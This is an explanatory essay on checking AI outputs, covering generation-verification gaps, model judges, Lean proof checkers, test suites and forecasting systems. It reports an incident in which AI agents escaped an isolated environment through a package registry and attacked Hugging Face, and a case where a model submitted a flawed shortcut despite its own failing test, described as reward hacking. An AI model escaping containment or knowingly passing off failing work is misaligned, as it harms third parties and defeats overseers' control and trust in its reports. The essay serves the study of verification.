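*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of questions for which at least one of *K* answers is right, minus the share for which the checker picks a right one. An accompanying blog post, *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen), gives an example using GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times. At least one answer was right for 82.8% of the questions. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, was right for only 45.5%, hardly better than taking the first answer (42.9%). The paper reports slightly different figures, 81.0% for at least one right answer and 47.4% for majority voting.

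The 82.8% makes the model look more capable than it is, because someone guessing at random among four options 100 times would almost certainly pick the right one at least once. In the same blog post, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a right answer among its 100 for 95.2% of the questions, but its majority vote was right for only 30.7%. It seems to have scattered its guesses more widely. The selection gap is easier to interpret for tasks where nobody succeeds by luck, such as writing a working patch.

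Weaver is the system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built to pick better answers by combining many unreliable checkers. It works as follows:

1. A collection of 33 models scores each answer. Some are language models prompted to act as judges, and others are reward models, which developers train to score answers.
2. Weaver converts every score into a yes or a no. It sets the cut-offs with a small sample of questions whose answers it knows, about 1% of the total, and drops verifiers that say yes or no too often to be useful.
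3. It estimates how reliable each remaining verifier is from how often the verifiers agree with one another.
4. It combines the votes into a probability that each answer is right and picks the answer with the highest probability.

The third step is the ingenious one because it needs almost no known answers. Suppose verifier *i* says yes to a right answer with probability *a*ᵢ and to a wrong one with probability *b*ᵢ, and that a share *p* of all answers are right. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, both say yes with probability

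*p* · *a*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ + (1 − *p*) · *b*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ

Weaver measures how often both verifiers approve an answer, and it estimates *p* from the small sample. With 33 verifiers there are hundreds of such pairs, and Weaver fits *a* and *b* to all of them at once. An approval from verifier *i* then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ. For example, a verifier that approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones doubles the odds, while one that approves 60% and 50% raises them by only a fifth.

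Weaver picked a right answer for 72.1% of the GPQA questions, which closed most of the gap. Across four benchmarks it averaged 87.7%, against 72.2% for majority voting and 91.9% for a perfect chooser. A plain average of the ten top-ranked reward models scored 41.3% on GPQA, slightly worse than taking the first answer without checking. Running all the verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. They report that it kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

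The method relies on the verifiers making independent mistakes, which is doubtful for models that learned from much the same text. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less and less because they shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also always picks an answer, so it had to pick a wrong one for the 19% of GPQA questions where, by the paper's figures, none of the 100 answers was right. An acceptor has to be able to reject every proposal, which is a different skill from choosing the best one.

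For patches, the selection gap appears smaller but harder to close. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model-based checker on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, with three candidate patches for each. On average, 76.1% of the candidates were correct. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 84.4% of the problems. The checker's picks solved 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement.

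### Harder to check than to solve

Several results suggest that checking gets harder as proposers improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison is fair because they used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. In the cases they examined closely, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

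Checkers rejected more of the right answers on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a checker often works out its own answer, gets it wrong, and so rejects a correct one. Replacing a small checker with GPT-4o, then a leading model, helped most when the problems were of medium difficulty and the generator was weak or middling. With a strong generator, neither checker added much. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact percentages are out of date. But the pattern depends on how strong the generator and checker are relative to each other, so it could easily recur with newer pairs.

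*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that language models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. This held across several benchmarks, including programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted right answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise correct. Giving them explicit criteria improved their checking.

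This result seems odd, because a model that can solve a problem with one right answer could check a proposed answer by solving the problem and comparing the two. Models probably don't do this reliably when given a plausible solution. An easy precaution is to have the checker write down its own answer before it sees the proposal, though on hard problems this risks the mistaken rejections that Zhou and colleagues describe.

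### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the opposite for facts. They trained models from four families on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They asked each model to supply the fact ("What cures this disease?") and to check it ("Does Hoibalbali cure this disease?"). In every family, the models learned to check a fact before they could supply it. When training moved on to other subjects, their ability to supply the facts also declined faster than their ability to check them.

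The same pattern appeared with real facts. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, it answered correctly half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about both versions, it accepts only Alice's about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's about 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so they have to look the score up.

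After further training on an updated fact, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A checker with this flaw might approve a proposal that relies on a rule the government repealed last year.

### How all of these can be true

Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap between checking and producing facts, and Song and colleagues found almost none. The results probably differ mainly because the researchers supplied the wrong answers in the basketball test, while the model had to check its own answers in the trivia test. Whatever leads a model to give a wrong answer also tends to make it accept that answer when checking. This is another reason to test a checker on the proposer's own errors.

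Comparing accuracy at checking with accuracy at solving also needs care, because random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right basketball score. A model that produces the right score 50% of the time and judges proposed scores correctly 60% of the time is a poor checker, even though its accuracy is higher at checking. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a checker would get by always giving the more likely verdict.

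Lu, Teehan and colleagues found larger gains on maths and logic puzzles, where a checker can follow the steps, than on questions that depend on specialised facts.

Finally, some checkers have much more information than others. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 93% of 200 patches, half of them right and half wrong, but the model could see a correct reference patch and the relevant tests. A team asking a model to fix a bug usually has no correct patch to compare with.

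### Measuring a checker on one's own task

Since published results depend so much on the pairing and the task, a team should measure its own. The procedure is simple:

1. Write down the requirement a proposal has to meet.
2. Collect proposals from the model that will do the real work, and establish which of them are right by some means that the checker won't have.
3. Give the same collection to every checker under consideration, in random order and without the outcomes.
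4. Count what share of the right proposals pass, and separately what share of the wrong ones pass.
5. Record the time and money each check costs, and what it would cost to do the task from scratch.
6. Repeat with fresh proposals whenever the proposer changes.

Using one fixed collection of proposals keeps the comparison fair. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, used a model to write eight patches for each of 500 software tasks, then saved the patches and reused them for every selection method, so that no method could look better because it got an easier batch.

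*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two pass rates should be counted separately. The researchers collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 software tasks and asked coding models to write tests that would tell them apart. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the best result of any model, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. A team that chose these tests by the first figure alone would discard about half of its correct patches. Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. For only 9.2% of the tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's tests reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one, and no other model did better.

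Writing tests is harder than most of the checking described so far. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that studies of the gap usually measure how well a model checks a solution against a standard someone else supplied. When a model writes the test, it has to produce the standard itself. In one software task, for example, a web server called Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it required an error message for an empty list, which nobody had asked for. The test therefore passed a patch that the official tests reject and failed one they accept.

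Establishing the true outcomes is the hardest step. Lu, Wang and colleagues relied on the official tests, which can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, about one in five. Before that count, the project's researchers had to revise or remove some of the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they required details specific to the reference patch. A team will count faulty patches as correct if its tests are too weak, and good patches as wrong if they are too strict. An engineer should therefore read at least a sample of the patches on which the checker and the recorded outcome disagree.

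### The procedure applied to patches

Suppose a team takes 100 bugs that its engineers fixed in the past few months, all with fixes the model can't have seen in training, and has the model write two patches for each, starting from the old code. Engineers who know how each bug turned out run every test written since then, read the patches, and conclude that 140 of the 200 are right and 60 are wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know the outcomes then checks all 200 with her usual tools. She passes 126 of the right patches (90%) and 15 of the wrong ones (25%).

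The same exercise gives all three quantities:

| Quantity | What the team found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost gap | A check takes 20 minutes, and writing a patch by hand takes 3 hours | Checking takes a ninth of the time |
| Checking gain | 70% of all patches are right, and 89% of those she passes (126 of 141) | 19 points |
| Selection gap | At least one patch is right for 84 bugs, and when she has to choose one for each bug, she picks a right one for 78 | 6 points |

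She also spends time on the patches she rejects. Checking all 200 takes about 67 hours, or 32 minutes for each good patch she passes. That is still far less than three hours, so the review is worthwhile unless the wrong patches she passes do serious damage.

The 25% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 60 wrong patches, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 37%. Better proposers make it harder to collect enough wrong patches, since a model that is wrong 5% of the time has to write about 1,200 patches to produce 60 wrong ones.

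Suppose the team switches to a better model, which gets 180 of 200 patches right. The reviewer still passes 90% of the right patches, but the remaining errors are subtler and she passes half of the 20 wrong ones. Of the patches she passes, 94% are right, so her checking gain has fallen from 19 points to 4. The team is still better off, because 10 bad patches get through where 15 did before, but it would have expected only 5 if it had relied on the old measurement. The measurement would go out of date even sooner if the developers trained the model to get patches past this reviewer.

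### Why hiring has no quick ground truth

Hiring fails most of Wei's conditions. Managers may disagree about what makes a good nurse or salesperson. The outcome takes about a year to appear, and the company can't try out all ten shortlisted candidates in the same post. Performance in the first year also depends on the team, the workload and luck, so it is a noisy measure of whether the manager chose well.

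The company can't calculate either pass rate. It knows how many of its hires turned out well or badly, but not how many good or bad candidates the manager turned down, so it lacks the totals to divide by. It can't calculate her checking gain either, because it doesn't know how the shortlisted candidates would have done on average. Even the share of hires who turn out well is hard to estimate. If seven out of ten do, the true rate could be from about 40% to 90%. And by the time a year's results are in, the company may well have replaced the model that drew up the shortlists.

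The company can still measure parts of the task. It could add made-up applications with known faults, such as an expired licence or impossible employment dates, to a practice batch and count how many the manager catches. It could also ask two experienced managers to judge the same 50 applications separately. If they agree hardly more often than chance, the company can't use either manager's verdicts as the known outcomes for testing a checker. It could also ask applicants for a work sample, such as an hour spent on a typical task from the job. The manager could check the sample within a day, but the company would still be assuming that people who do well in that hour do well in the job.

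## Choosing a machine verifier and knowing what its approval means

Pass rates measure how a checker did on one collection of proposals. The kind of checker determines what its approval means for the next proposal. The table lists kinds of checkers from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether it is the statement people wanted | A bad proof fails at once, but a wrong statement passes until somebody reads it |
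| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the test inputs | Every other input | A user or a later test runs into a bad input |
| Model that judges | The judge found no fault it considered serious | Faults the judge can't recognise | Somebody checks a sample by other means |
| Forecasting rule | The score follows from the rule and the evidence available at the time | Whether the forecast is right | The outcome arrives months or years later, if at all |

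A proposal usually has to meet several requirements, and each can have its own verifier. For a patch that changes how a program stores dates, a proof checker could establish that the conversion preserves every date, tests could check that old files still open, and a model could assess the code's readability. The team should record which requirement each approval covers.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel has no bugs, it is a sound verifier for the formal statement, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

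The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, relied on this heavily. As Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts, Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026, written with Anthropic's Claude. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and nobody had written it out for human readers. Outsiders checked it within about a day:

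1. They rebuilt the proof on their own machines.
2. They listed the axioms it used, to make sure that it contained no hidden assumptions.
3. They compared the theorem with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
4. They ran the proof through Lean's kernel again, and through several independently written checkers.

Two organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, then certified both the statement and the proof. People had written the Mathlib statement years earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier one.

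Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a long proof that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to search it for errors and suggested formalising it. Formalising the last step in Lean meant stating separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and Fukui then saw that the manuscript contained no proof of it. A proof checker is useful here because a failed proof leaves a specific gap that the author can examine.

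Proof checkers also work for software. De Moura (2026), the original developer of the Lean language, described in the talk *Lean* how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gibibyte, at any compression level, returns the original. No test suite could try that many inputs. But a "compressor" that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or whether other programs can read the compressed files, so a team would still want the tests.

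### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Like the sorting program that returns an empty list, the idle compressor meets the written requirement but is useless. The kernel can't detect this because it has no access to what people meant. A person therefore has to accept the statement, which is a separate decision from accepting the proof. Fukui calls the choice of the formal statement "the real review".

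In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean files. One file states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, which is a weaker claim than the Riemann hypothesis. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that a Lean certificate shows only that the statement in the file is a theorem. People still have to read the definitions to check that the file's zeta function and region are the ones number theorists mean. OpenAI's catalogue listed its own review status as unchecked.

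A public announcement can claim more than the verified theorem proves. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published material narrowed the claim. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the proof covers the equations with an added force, a version that mathematicians expect to be much easier. The Lean certificate covers this version, so someone who read only the headline would overestimate what had been verified.

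A paper that accompanies a Lean proof needs its own check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the original proof was still wrong. A model that keeps revising until Lean accepts its proof need not preserve the original argument, and has to replace that argument if it is wrong.

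Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and the mismatches they document don't undermine the main Lean theorem because they are in intermediate steps. But these mismatches matter to someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper. A software team has the same problem when a model supplies a patch with a written explanation. The tests check the code but not the explanation, so an engineer who relies on the explanation next year may find that it doesn't match the code.

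Having a model translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, because somebody must then check the translation. Deciding whether to accept the statement is usually easier, because the statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter than the proof.

Some requirements, such as crediting earlier work, never appear in the formal statement. Axios reported that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Liu describes a similar dispute over ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. Researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Lean can't check whether earlier work was credited, and it would likewise approve a correct patch that a model had copied from a competitor's code. The acceptor has to check such requirements separately.

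The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed one soundness bug in 2026 that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later fixed three more found through adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A user would see nothing wrong, because Lean would accept the proof. Running several independent checkers, as the volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, is a good precaution because separate checkers are unlikely to share a bug.

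It also matters whether anyone ran the check. Liu reports that about half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days there were three withdrawals for a sign error and fourteen revisions.

### Finding one example and ruling out all of them

Kang and Kim use a distinction from logic to explain why a checker can settle some questions and not others. Let *R*(*a*, *w*) be any check that a computer can always finish, where *w* is a candidate for a problem *a*. A *Σ₁ statement* has the form "there is a *w* for which *R*(*a*, *w*) holds", and a *Π₁ statement* has the form "*R*(*a*, *w*) holds for every *w*".

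"This theorem has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, so one proof establishes it, and the kernel can check that proof in finite time. "This program never reveals a password" is a Π₁ statement because it covers every input and every number of steps. Testing can refute it by finding one bad input but does not prove it, even after a million harmless inputs.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim show that under mild conditions no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe either, however good its proposer is. Suppose a model proposes harmful inputs for a program, a computer tries a fixed number of them, and the system answers "unsafe" if one works and "safe" otherwise. The system is always right when it answers "unsafe", but it must wrongly answer "safe" for infinitely many programs. If it were wrong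 about only finitely many, somebody could correct those answers with a stored list, and the resulting procedure would be right about every program, which Kang and Kim show is impossible.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. They got out through the package registry, a component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tests had established only that the environment withstood the attacks someone had tried.

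A team can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step the program can take, and rules out the bad event. For example, if an account starts at zero or more and the program refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, no sequence of transactions can overdraw it. The proof covers infinitely many sequences without testing any of them. But such a proof may be hard to find, and some safe programs have none in a given formal theory.

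Even a valid proof of safety depends on four assumptions: the checker is sound, the logical theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by "safe", and the mathematical model matches the deployed system. In July the last assumption would have failed, because the tests treated the registry only as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make the real registry send requests. A correct proof about the tested model would not have revealed the escape either.

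The undecidability result concerns all possible programs at once, so it has little bearing on whether a team can prove its own payment system safe. Kang and Kim also concede that, strictly, Turing's theorem doesn't apply to a real computer, which has finite memory. A computer with *n* bits has at most 2ⁿ states, though that is far too many to check one by one. They sensibly advise building a system so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of looking for a proof afterwards. But nobody knows how to write the statement that would have to be proved about a new employee's future conduct.

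### Test suites

Most teams have to rely on tests, and tests can cover much less than you'd expect from their number. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark task that asked for a program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only stretches. The program had to be faster than the standard NumPy library. Two tests checked correctness on matrices of nine sizes, but both reset the random number generator to the same value, so they used the same nine matrices. A speed test generated 100 more matrices of each size but didn't check the answers.

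One model submitted a program with a shortcut for 2×2 matrices. The shortcut is correct in exact arithmetic but can lose all precision when the entries differ enormously in size. The benchmark gave the program full marks, but Sun and colleagues' verifier tested 4,083 arrays and found one on which the program violated the condition stated in the task.

They call this reward hacking, though it could also be an ordinary rounding bug. Worse, one of the model's own tests had reported such a failure, and the model submitted the shortcut anyway. A team can guard against this with little effort by drawing fresh inputs for each run, including extreme values, and checking the answer in every test that produces one.

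When a test fails, the input that caused the failure is useful to the proposer. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured this using a search procedure that repaired small programs by changing their AND, OR and XOR operations. Each program had eight yes-or-no inputs. Trying candidates blindly took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. Using each failed input to discard other candidates cut this to about ten, although the discarding also took computation. Both methods eventually solved all 2,187 tasks.

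The feedback made the search faster without changing which programs could pass. Permission to edit more of the program did change that, raising the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187. If the share of accepted patches suddenly rises, a team should therefore check whether the model has become better at finding good patches, or whether somebody has widened its permissions or loosened the tests.

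### Models that judge

A model can judge things that are hard to prove or test, such as whether a proof written in English is right or a patch is easy to maintain. According to Lu, anyone treating such a model as a sound verifier must first establish that every answer it accepts, using any record it may rely on, is correct for the task. If its verdicts vary by chance, its probability of accepting any given answer must also be either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, so that repeated checks can distinguish the answers it usually accepts from those it usually rejects.

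Under these conditions, a majority vote of *N* independent checks is wrong with probability at most *e*^(−*N*/18), so 83 checks bring the error below 1%. Voting doesn't help when the judge is usually wrong about the case at hand. If a judge accepts a certain faulty patch nine times out of ten, a single check has a 10% chance of catching the fault, but a majority vote of 83 checks will almost certainly approve the patch.

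Using several models helps only as far as they make different mistakes, so three judges that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Weaver, which combines many unreliable checkers, also helps less when the checkers make the same mistakes.

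Judges' scores can also be hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues found that 139 of 180 scores from Kwok and colleagues' model-based checker lay between 0.45 and 0.55. A difference of a few hundredths may decide which attempt wins, and the scores don't show what the model checked.

### Recorded evidence in Agent-as-a-Verifier

Sun and colleagues' alternative requires evidence that somebody else can inspect and rerun. An ordinary program coordinates six model roles:

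1. The first model turns the finished work into a list of claims before any checks run.
2. The second derives the requirements for the final result from the task description and basic information about the starting files. It can't see the work or the proposer's account of it, so the proposer can't reduce the task to "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic attacks the requirements from both sides, by looking for a wrong result that would meet them and a right result that would not.
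4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate.
5. The coordinating program combines the findings into a verdict. A crashed or unavailable check never counts as a success.

The system separates the proposer's log from the files the proposer delivered. If the log is the only evidence for a result, the verdict is "unverified".

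Sun and colleagues tested their system on 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of computer tasks. Each task had five saved attempts, some of which had passed and some failed. Their system picked a passing attempt for 30 tasks. Kwok and colleagues' method did so for 24 with the same judging model, and for about 28 in its best published version, which used a different model. The lead of about two tasks over that version could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues also counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, which favours a system with few possible verdicts.

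When the verifier gave an agent feedback during its work, the agent solved 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 computer tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. The runs with feedback took about ten times as long, and the comparison did not control for the amount of computing, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

The verifier got six tasks wrong in the first test. In two, it approved a failing attempt because it relied on data the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read a requirement too literally. For example, one task named three software libraries, and the verifier rejected a working program for also importing a standard module called sys. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. A stronger judging model corrected some other errors but still relied on the agent's own data and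 read requirements too literally.

"Verified" here means that the listed checks passed on the delivered work and that the acceptor can repeat them. The models may still have listed the wrong requirements, so a reviewer with ten minutes should probably start with that list, just as a mathematician should read the statement of a Lean theorem before trusting its proof.

### Looking for errors with OSVerify

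OSVerify, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, looks for a reason to reject a solution. It divides the solution into parts, then divides those into smaller parts. A proposer lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, and a validator sees the full solution with one alleged error at a time. The validator classifies each error 16 times as not real, minor or substantial. If any error gets enough "substantial" verdicts, OSVerify rejects the solution.

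The researchers compared OSVerify with majority-style voting by the same model, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. On research-level mathematics, voting rejected 36% of wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 58%, or 62% after the researchers trained the validator. With the trained version, an expert would have to read about 38 of every 100 wrong solutions, instead of 64 with voting. On competition problems, the trained version rejected 90% of wrong solutions and voting rejected 38%.

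These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The research-level set contained only 35 correct solutions, so the 5% limit allowed one wrongful rejection. The researchers also chose the cut-offs on the same solutions they used to measure performance.

They then ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints. It found a mistake in each, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected. Liu, who helped build OSVerify, reports that it also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture after 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had found none. But the builders chose which cases to report, so the cases don't show how often OSVerify misses errors or raises false alarms.

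A rejection from OSVerify is more informative than a pass because it includes a specific alleged error that a person can examine. A pass only means that the search found nothing convincing and that an expert should read the solution. A hiring manager could similarly have a model point out specific inconsistencies in an application, such as two full-time jobs with overlapping dates, and then ask the applicant about them.

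### Forecasts when the outcome comes later

Nobody can check today whether a business strategy or a new employee will succeed, but a fixed program can apply a stated rule to a stated body of evidence and save its forecast for people to grade later. RouteCast, Manchuliantsau's system for ranking strategies, works this way. Models propose a strategy as a series of stages and extract evidence about each. The program takes a starting probability for each stage from a fixed source, such as a table of comparable cases, adjusts it for supporting and contrary evidence, and calculates the value of the whole strategy.

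For two stages with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a final value *V*, the formula is

value = −*c*₁ + *p*₁(−*c*₂ + *p*₂*V*)

The company pays for the second stage only if the first succeeds. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of success, a national launch costs $2 million and has a 40% chance of success, and a successful launch is worth $20 million. The strategy's expected value is then −1 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.4 × 20) = $2 million.

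The weakness is that a model still decides which stages to list. If it leaves out the launch, the trusted program correctly applies the same formula and gets −1 + 0.5 × 20 = $9 million, but that figure omits the cost of the launch. Manchuliantsau found this problem in internal testing and proposes a program that checks for gaps between the stages.

Testing such a system on past cases is also difficult, because the judging model's training data may include the outcomes. In Manchuliantsau's start-up test, the language model's score rose from 68% to 76% when it was given the companies' names. This may be because its training data covered some of them, though the sample is too small to be sure. RouteCast's score has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 98%, so the test doesn't establish that it does better than chance. Dividing the strategies into stages gave a lower score, which also couldn't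 be distinguished from chance. Manchuliantsau published these weak results despite developing a commercial version, which is reassuring.

A better test is to save forecasts before the outcomes exist. Manchuliantsau proposes fixing the milestones in advance and checking them after 30, 90 and 180 days, or whatever periods suit the field. Besides the ranking, the test should measure *calibration*, which is whether events the system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A company could, for example, record a forecast of each new employee's chance of passing probation.

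RouteCast also suggests what to test first, by multiplying the uncertainty about each stage by how much depends on it. A manager can do this roughly without a program. If the job depends on experience with one piece of software and the application is vague about that experience, she should start the interview by having the applicant use the software.

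## Setting the threshold, the number of proposals and the proposer's reward

A team that has measured its checker's pass rates still has to decide how strict to make the check, how many proposals to allow the model per task, and what to reward the model for in training. These settings affect one another. A check that works acceptably on single proposals can end up accepting mostly wrong ones if the model may keep trying, and it becomes even less reliable if developers have trained the model to pass it.

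### More tries bring more output and more errors

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right proposals and 10% of wrong ones. Half the tasks are easy, which here means that 20% of the model's proposals are right, and half are hard, with only 2% right. Nobody knows beforehand which tasks are easy. The team can allow one proposal per task, or up to ten, stopping at the first one that passes. On average, 1,000 tasks then turn out like this:

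| | One try | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an accepted proposal | 188 | 830 |
| Accepted and right | 99 | 384 |
| Accepted and wrong | 89 | 446 |
| Share of accepted proposals that are right | 53% | 46% |

Ten tries produce almost four times as many right results, but five times as many wrong ones.

To derive these figures, let *p* be the share of proposals that are right, *t* the share of right proposals that pass and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass. A single proposal passes with probability

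*s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and a proposal that has passed is right with probability *tp*/*s*. All of *N* tries fail with probability (1 − *s*)ᴺ, so the chance that a task ends with an accepted proposal is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ, and the chance that it ends with a right one is

(*tp*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula for a system that draws all *N* proposals and picks at random among those that pass. Stopping at the first proposal that passes gives the same probabilities.

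For the easy tasks, *s* is 0.26 and *tp*/*s* is 69%. For the hard ones, they are 0.116 and 16%. *tp*/*s* doesn't depend on the number of tries, so on an easy task a proposal accepted on the tenth try is as reliable as one accepted on the first. Overall reliability falls with more tries because the mix of tasks changes. Easy tasks mostly get an accepted proposal early, so later tries go increasingly to hard tasks, where most accepted proposals are wrong. Hard tasks supply 31% of the acceptances with one try and 43% with up to ten. Only 32% of the proposals accepted on the tenth try are right. With unlimited tries, every task would end with an accepted proposal, and 42% of those proposals would be right.

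The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. A model that is shown why its last attempt failed may do better on the next one, but it also learns what the checker looks for.

A manager who keeps asking for new shortlists until somebody impresses her follows the same procedure. If thirty people fail her interview and the thirty-first passes, she should trust that result a little less than if the first person had passed, because the failures suggest that few suitable people applied.

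### Repeated attempts on real tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"). They examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. They had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The benchmark's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the original tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no program that passed scored 0.

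Even with no charge for computing, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was zero. The tasks fell into an easy group and a hard group, as in the example above, and errors rose with the number of tries for the same reason. Errors rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

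They also derived a limit on how much repeated attempts can help a weak model. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's programs that pass the tests, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy, however many attempts it makes. Several of the models they tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other ways, such as ignoring the naming style the prompt asked for.

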